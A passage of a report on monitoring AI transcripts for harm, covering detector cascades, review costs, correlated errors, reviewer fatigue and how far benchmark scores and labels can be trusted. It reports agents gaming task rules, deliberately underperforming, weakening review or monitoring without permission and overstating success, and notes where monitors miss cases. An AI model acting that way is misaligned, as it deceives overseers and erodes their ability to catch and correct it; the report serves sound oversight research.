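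McKenzie and colleagues tested a similar system for finding conversations with serious potential consequences, such as medical advice. Their best probe caught 43% of these at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 55% for the best language model. They then sent the conversations whose probe scores were closest to the median to a language model and averaged the two scores. With a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, sending 40% of the conversations worked as well as using the model alone to score all of them.

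This way of choosing cases works because half the test conversations were high-stakes, so the median score fell near the boundary between high-stakes conversations and the rest. In ordinary traffic, almost everything is harmless, so the median conversation is an ordinary harmless one. A company would need to escalate the highest-scoring conversations instead, or set thresholds as Kramár and colleagues did.

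### A worked example

Suppose a company has 100,000 transcripts, 100 of them harmful. A cheap detector with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate reads all of them. An LLM judge with 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate reads the transcripts it flags, and people read the ones the judge flags.

| Detector | Transcripts read | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
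| Cheap detector | 100,000 | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8 |
| LLM judge | 5,085 | 81 | 100 | 45 |

People therefore read about 181 transcripts. At 30 minutes each, that takes about 90 hours, compared with 2,540 hours without the judge and 50,000 hours to read every transcript. A person can read about 7,200 words in 30 minutes, so longer transcripts would need more time or highlighted passages.

Even at the earlier prices for 20,000-word traces, Haiku 5.5 could read all 100,000 transcripts for about $285, and Sonnet 5.5 could judge the 5,085 for about $290. The reviewers would cost about $2,700. Replacing Haiku with a free probe would save only about $285, while a judge that raised half as many false alarms would save about $750 of reviewers' time.

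In exchange for these savings, the company misses 19 transcripts, ten because of the cheap detector and nine because of the judge. The ten are hard to find afterwards because they are scattered among 94,915 transcripts that nobody checked. If the company had people read 1,000 of those at random, they would have about a 10% chance of finding even one.

### If the detectors make the same mistakes

The example assumes that the two detectors' errors are independent, but this makes little difference to recall. If each detector catches 90% of harmful transcripts, the share that both catch must be between 80% and 90%, and independence gives 81%. The share is higher if the detectors tend to miss the same transcripts, because fewer of the judge's misses are then transcripts that the cheap detector caught.

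The number of false alarms depends much more on whether the two detectors make the same mistakes. The judge would wrongly flag 2% of the 99,900 harmless transcripts, or 1,998, if it read them all. If its errors are independent of the cheap detector's, only 100 of these reach people. If the same transcripts confuse both detectors, which could easily happen if both react to the same technical vocabulary, all 1,998 could. Reviewers would then need about 1,040 hours instead of 90, and only 4% of what they read would be harmful.

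Anthropic's results suggest that such overlap is common. The single classifier refused 0.038% of real queries, and the first cascade refused 0.036%, even though its first-stage classifier passed only about a tenth of traffic to the second stage. If the two stages' errors had been independent, the first stage should have removed about 90% of the false alarms. The comparison is rough because the second-stage classifier was a newer model and some of the refusals were probably correct. Still, the first stage seems to have saved computation without removing many false alarms.

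Using different kinds of detector should reduce the overlap in their errors. Anthropic found that the expensive classifier's scores correlated less with the probe's than with another text classifier's. But it measured this on attempts to get weapons information, so the result is weak evidence about harmless chemistry questions. McKenzie and colleagues found that adding a weaker language model to their probe improved the results, which suggests that the two made different errors.

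A company can measure the overlap directly by running both detectors on the same random sample of harmless transcripts and calculating the judge's false positive rate on those the cheap detector flagged. If that rate is 20% instead of 2%, people will receive about 1,080 transcripts instead of 181.

The effect of shared mistakes also depends on how the company combines the verdicts. If it flags a transcript when either detector does, two detectors with 90% recall catch 99% of harmful transcripts if their misses are independent, but only 90% if they miss the same ones. Two text-based judges could miss the same transcript if the same excuse in its trace misleads both. Flagging on either verdict would also send nearly 7,000 harmless transcripts to human reviewers in this example, so it makes sense only when a miss would be very harmful.

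### When reviewers get tired

A company could catch more harm by lowering its thresholds to send human reviewers more cases, if they read the extra cases as carefully as the rest. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled what happens if they don't. Turan labelled 125 actions by coding agents, such as installing a package or deleting files, as safe, needing approval or unacceptable. A language model then gave each action a risk score, and actions above a threshold went to a reviewer.

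The reviewer was a formula. Its chance of catching a dangerous action after ℓ reviews was

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is perfect for 25 cases, then loses two percentage points with each further case until it catches only 20%. The table compares the best threshold with sending every action to the reviewer.

| Capacity | Best share to send (%) | Dangerous actions missed at that share (%) | Missed when sending everything (%) |
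|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64 | 56 | 69 |
| 25 | 64 | 42 | 57 |
| 50 | 72 | 22 | 39 |

Beyond a certain point, more review made the outcome worse, but no person reviewed anything in this experiment. Turan assumed the shape and speed of reviewers' fatigue rather than measuring them, and says the result follows from those assumptions. The study also used three language-model personas in place of human labellers, but only to see how much reviewers might disagree about risk. The personas' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52.

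The result also depends on the order of review. In the formula, even an exhausted reviewer catches 20% of dangerous actions, so extra cases increase the number missed only by pushing dangerous ones later in the queue. If the reviewer saw the highest-risk cases first, adding lower-risk cases at the end could never increase the number missed in this model. Sorting isn't always practical when an agent is waiting for permission to act, but a company reviewing finished transcripts can sort them by score and stop when its reviewers run out of time.

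The formula also leaves out breaks, so the modeled reviewer never recovers from fatigue. In the worked example, 90 hours of review is about 11 working days for one person, and a team could divide the work. If the detectors share false alarms, review could take 1,040 hours, or about 130 working days for one person. Whether fatigue becomes a problem may therefore depend more on how much the automated detectors' mistakes overlap than on how quickly people tire.

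## How far the test scores can be trusted

A company planning a review system needs to know how often its detectors miss harm and how often they raise false alarms. It usually has to start with published tests, which differ from ordinary traffic in transcript length, how common harm is, and who judged what was harmful.

### Short and dense, or long and artificial

Most natural reasoning traces in published benchmarks are short and contain a high proportion of harmful sentences. In *HarmThoughts*, 69% of sentences are harmful and the average trace has 56 sentences. For *TRACE*, Wu and colleagues limited each output to 6,000 tokens, or about 4,500 words, and dropped incomplete ones. Running 1,993 prompts through four models should have produced 7,972 outputs, but they kept 5,000. The missing 37% probably include many of the longest traces.

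In tests with long texts, such as *LongGuard*, harmful passages are rare, but they are complete items taken from short-text datasets and inserted into text from other sources. A detector may flag such a passage because it looks out of place rather than because it is harmful.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) acknowledges that misuse is rarer in the real world than in a benchmark built to study it. Because F1 changes with the base rate, the paper instead reports recall with the false positive rate held below 10%. This makes the results easier to apply to real traffic, but 10% is a generous limit. If one transcript in a hundred is harmful, a detector with perfect recall and a 10% false positive rate would have a precision of only about 9%.

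### Transcripts from real work

METR's *MALT* (2025) is the closest thing to a benchmark of natural transcripts. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, collected 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks. In 103 of them, a model got around the rules of its task without being prompted to. One agent, asked to make a training script run faster, linked to the original model instead of training a new one.

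The best monitors caught 80% to 90% of bad runs at a 5% false positive rate. METR measured this on the 2,690 runs that people had reviewed, 62% of which contained bad behaviour. About nine in ten of the bad runs came from models that METR had instructed to misbehave, mostly by deliberately underperforming. METR warns that these examples are often obvious and may be unrealistic. If only 1% of runs were bad, about 15% of the runs these monitors flagged would actually be bad.

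The other 8,229 runs are presumed harmless, but nobody has checked them thoroughly, and METR expects about 6% of the labels to be wrong. That would be roughly 490 bad runs, nearly five times the number of confirmed natural cases of rule-breaking. A perfect detector would flag them all and appear to have a 6% false positive rate, so these runs can't show whether a detector meets a 1% limit. METR also searched for bad runs using keywords and unusual scores, so their frequency in the dataset is a poor guide to the true base rate.

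*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a better idea of base rates. For the post, Claude Opus 5 judged 8,600 real coding sessions. In the public part of the data, 1.9% of sessions contained a severe case of an agent weakening review or monitoring without permission, and 1.8% contained a severe case of an agent overstating its success.

These sessions are natural and the misconduct is fairly rare, but the labels are a judge model's verdicts. The checking was mainly meant to remove false positives, so most of it went to sessions the judge had already flagged. Severe cases were spot-checked, and a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, argued against each severe verdict. A comparison with a small hand-labelled set could reveal some misses, but the true rates of misconduct may well be higher.

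None of these datasets combines long natural transcripts, rare harm, and labels that people have verified for both flagged and unflagged passages. Building one would be expensive because someone would have to read a great deal of harmless text to find a few harmful passages.

### When a model decides the right answer

Many benchmarks reduce this cost by having models write the labels. The score then measures agreement with the labelling model, and agreement can be higher or lower than accuracy. Suppose a share e₁ of the labels is wrong, a share e₂ of the detector's verdicts is wrong, and both are wrong on a share s of the items. With only two possible labels, being wrong together counts as agreement, so

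measured accuracy = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2s

Label errors can make a good detector look worse or better than it is, depending on whether the detector makes the same errors. If the labels and the detector are each wrong 10% of the time, the detector's true accuracy is 90%. Its measured accuracy is 82% if the errors are independent, but 100% if they are identical.

Shared errors are most likely when the labeller and detector come from the same developer, learned from similar data or follow the same instructions. In *TRACE*, one of the three labellers was a Qwen model, another Qwen model wrote some of the traces, and Qwen3Guard was one of the guards tested. There is no sign in Qwen3Guard's middling scores on traces that this overlap helped it, but a majority vote can remove an error only if most of the labellers don't share it.

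The human checks behind the labels vary greatly:

| Benchmark | Source of the labels | What people checked |
|---|---|---|
| ReasoningShield test set | Three safety researchers | Every trace |
| *MALT* | People, plus presumed-harmless runs | 2,690 of 10,919 runs |
| *AutoMonitor-Bench* | Existing datasets and the way the team built each item | Specification gaming, by two reviewers |
| *TRACE* | Majority of three models | Items without a word-for-word quotation |
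| *HarmThoughts* | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 691 sentences from 13 traces |

Human checks help only if they cover the doubtful cases. In *TRACE*, nobody reviewed a wrong verdict if it was backed by an accurate quotation, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some noise may remain. In *HarmThoughts*, the examples in Claude's instructions came from the hand-labelled sentences, so those sentences can't independently test Claude's labels.

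Sometimes the way a team builds a test item determines its label, so no one has to judge it. For their sycophancy items, Yang and colleagues asked a model a question with a known answer, then asked again with a misleading hint. They kept the item only if the model was right at first and switched to the hint's wrong answer the second time. This is strong evidence that the hint caused the error.

The labels for harmful requests are less convincing. They come from a dataset in which people chose the better of two replies, which can still be harmful. Some of the monitors' apparent false alarms on these items may therefore be correct. The two reviewers for specification gaming were PhD students trained in psychology and data science, but the items included software, medical judgement and responses to security incidents.

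### Human labels can be wrong too

Having people write every label wouldn't remove the problem. In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) examined the human labels in TRAIL, the set of 148 agent traces. In one trace, an agent repeatedly called a tool with badly formed arguments. In steps 4 and 5 the annotators blamed the tool call, but in steps 6 and 7 they blamed the model that wrote the arguments. An evaluator that always blamed the model would match the labels in only two of the four steps, although the mistake was the same in all four.

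Madvil and colleagues also found overlapping categories in TRAIL and explanations that contradict the marked text. They work for Deepchecks and tested the company's own evaluation method on TRAIL, and they give examples but no error rate. The examples are still convincing, because anyone can see the inconsistency in the labels.

The paper's headline result also needs careful reading because it measures only precision. The method's reported "localization accuracy" on software traces was 86%, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 reading the whole trace, but this accuracy is defined as the share of flagged steps that match a human label. A method could flag one obvious error per trace, miss all the others and still score 100%.

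### How much the judge's wording matters

A judge's instructions can change a safety score as much as a real difference between models can. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) had six models answer 400 requests from HarmBench, then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge every reply with 12 sets of instructions that all defined harm in the same way.

The judge labeled between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's replies harmful depending on its instructions, a difference of 24.2 percentage points. Some instructions asked for a claim-by-claim analysis, others asked for an overall verdict, and some gave the judge an expert persona. These differences affected the rate less than ordinary rewording did, which changed it by up to 20.1 points among instructions of the same type.

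Copyright requests account for about 10 of the roughly 12 points by which the average across all six models moved, because they made up a quarter of the test and the share of replies the judge rated harmful varied by 39.6 points. For chemical and biological requests, that share varied by only 4.3 points, which is somewhat reassuring for anyone mainly concerned with weapons. But the average rate in that category was 5.5%, so different wording could still change the apparent number of harmful replies by a large factor.

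The safest and least safe models kept their ranks under every wording, but those in the middle often changed order, so a small lead in a safety ranking may mean very little. Zhang had no human labels to show which wording was most accurate. The study also used final answers rather than reasoning traces, and a single main judge, so the effect on traces could be larger or smaller.

When a model also writes a benchmark's labels, the wording of its instructions affects which verdicts count as correct, just as the wording of the detector's instructions affects the verdicts themselves.

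### Misses and false alarms in *AutoMonitor-Bench*

Yang and colleagues measured the effect of instructions on misses and false alarms separately. Across their 22 models, miss rates ranged from under 10% to about 70%. Models with fewer misses tended to have more false alarms, but the correlation was only moderate (−0.54). Some models did worse than others on both measures, so a company can't assume that a monitor with many false alarms misses less.

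Four of the models received three kinds of instructions: to answer yes or no, to quote evidence for any misbehaviour, or to answer yes or no after reading a few labelled examples. Each cell shows the miss rate followed by the false alarm rate.

| Monitor | Yes or no (%) | With evidence (%) | With examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36 / 32 | 25 / 50 | 18 / 48 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17 / 41 | 13 / 53 | 22 / 35 |
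| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15 / 36 | 7 / 58 | 11 / 46 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30 / 39 | 20 / 36 | 30 / 29 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that changing the instructions mainly trades one kind of error for the other. The first three models fit this pattern. When they had to give evidence, misses fell by 4 to 11 points, but false alarms rose by 12 to 22. A judge that has to look for quotable evidence may start to mistake harmless text for it. For Qwen3-14B, however, asking for evidence reduced both kinds of error.

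All the false alarm rates in the table are far too high for ordinary traffic. If 1% of items were harmful, about 2% of the items Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged with yes-or-no instructions would be harmful. The rates may not apply to current monitors reading ordinary transcripts, because the models tested are older and relatively cheap, and the test includes deliberately difficult harmless items.

Miss rates also differ widely between kinds of misbehaviour, which an overall rate doesn't show. With yes-or-no instructions, GPT-4o-mini missed 49% of safety and permission violations but 18% of specification gaming items. DeepSeek-V3 missed only 1% of the safety violations but 33% of the sycophancy items.

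Training on one kind of misbehaviour can widen these gaps. When Yang and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model on examples of insecure code, its miss rate on similar examples fell from 59% to zero, but its miss rate on specification gaming in code rose from 49% to 86%. A vendor could truthfully report the first result and leave out the second.

### Misses that nobody sees

A company can measure precision by having people check what its detector flags. Recall is much harder to measure, because the missed transcripts are among those nobody reads. Complaints and later incidents reveal some of them, but probably not a representative sample.

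Content moderators also face the problem that a filter can have high accuracy and still miss most harmful text. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, built a keyword filter for 1.7 million online comments, of which about 100,000 were toxic. The filter classified nearly 95% of comments correctly but caught only 33% of the toxic ones. Because so few comments were toxic, a filter that flagged nothing would have classified 94% correctly.

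To estimate recall, a company can take a random sample of unflagged items and have people label it. If the detector flagged F items with precision P and left U unflagged, and a share p of the unflagged items is harmful, then

recall = FP / (FP + Up)

where FP here means F times P. In Wei and colleagues' test, the filter correctly removed about 33,000 comments, and 4.1% of the remaining 1.64 million were toxic. That leaves about 67,000 missed comments and gives a recall of 33%.

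The difficulty is estimating p when it is small. To get within 20% of the true value with 95% confidence, the sample needs about

n = 1.96² × (1 − p) / (0.2² × p)

items. For a p of 4.1%, that is about 2,250 comments. If one unflagged transcript in 1,000 is harmful, it is about 96,000 transcripts, or 48,000 hours of work at 30 minutes each.

Stratified sampling reduces the number of items people have to label. A second classifier scores the unflagged items and sorts them into groups, and people read more items from the groups where harm is most uncertain. The calculation weights each group by its true size, so a poor classifier makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias the estimate. In Wei and colleagues' simulation, the best version needed as few as half the labels that simple random sampling did. People still have to label the sampled items themselves, because relying on a classifier's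 labels would bring its errors into the estimate.

### What zero misses can prove

Finding no harm in a sample doesn't show that there is none. If a share m of the unflagged items is harmful, the chance of finding nothing in n random items is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for m gives an upper limit, at 95% confidence, of about

m = 3/n

Suppose people read 1,000 random transcripts out of a million unflagged ones and find no harm. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the harmful share is about 3/1,000, so as many as 3,000 harmful transcripts could remain in the million. If the detector had correctly flagged 900, its recall could be anywhere from 23% to 100%.

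Stratification doesn't remove this limit. If the second classifier puts 990,000 of the transcripts in its lowest-risk group, and people check 1,000 of those and find nothing harmful, the group could still contain almost 3,000 harmful transcripts.

The second method, planting known cases, can test both the whole system and its human reviewers. It takes far fewer items because every planted case is harmful. If the detector catches all 60 planted cases, its miss rate on such cases could still be as high as 5%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 cases without a miss.

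The cases also have to be independent. If the 60 cases are six variations on each of ten passages, and the detector always treats the variations alike, they provide only ten separate tests. The miss rate could then be as high as 26%.

Planted cases test detection only of the kinds of harm a company thought to plant. Random samples can reveal kinds of harm that nobody expected, but they contain very few harmful items. Using both makes sense, and the company can model new planted cases on any real misses it finds in the random samples.

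The count should cover the whole review process. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* points out that Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag synthetic harmful transcripts, but not how often those transcripts reach a human reviewer. Later filters can discard flagged transcripts, and reviewers can misjudge the ones that remain.

### What a report on a detector should state

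A report should give a reader enough information to estimate how the detector would do on different traffic:

- **The test material.** This includes the length of the transcripts, the share that is harmful, whether the harm arose naturally, and how many items the testers excluded. It should also say whether the detector read the full reasoning. METR found that this was key to detecting deliberate underperformance but made little difference for rule-breaking.
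- **The labels.** The report should name whoever wrote them, say which ones people checked and how the testers chose those, and give the level of agreement. If a model wrote the labels, its instructions belong in the report too.
- **The detector's settings.** Readers need the exact model version, full instructions and threshold, along with the range of scores across several reasonable wordings.
- **The errors.** Recall and the false positive rate should appear separately, with the underlying counts, for each kind of harm, length and position. Refusals and unreadable verdicts need their own count.
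- **Performance in use.** A company should state the precision it expects at its own base rate, the number of planted cases and random samples it checked, and the upper limit on misses that those numbers allow. The recall figure should count only cases that reviewers finally recognised as harmful.
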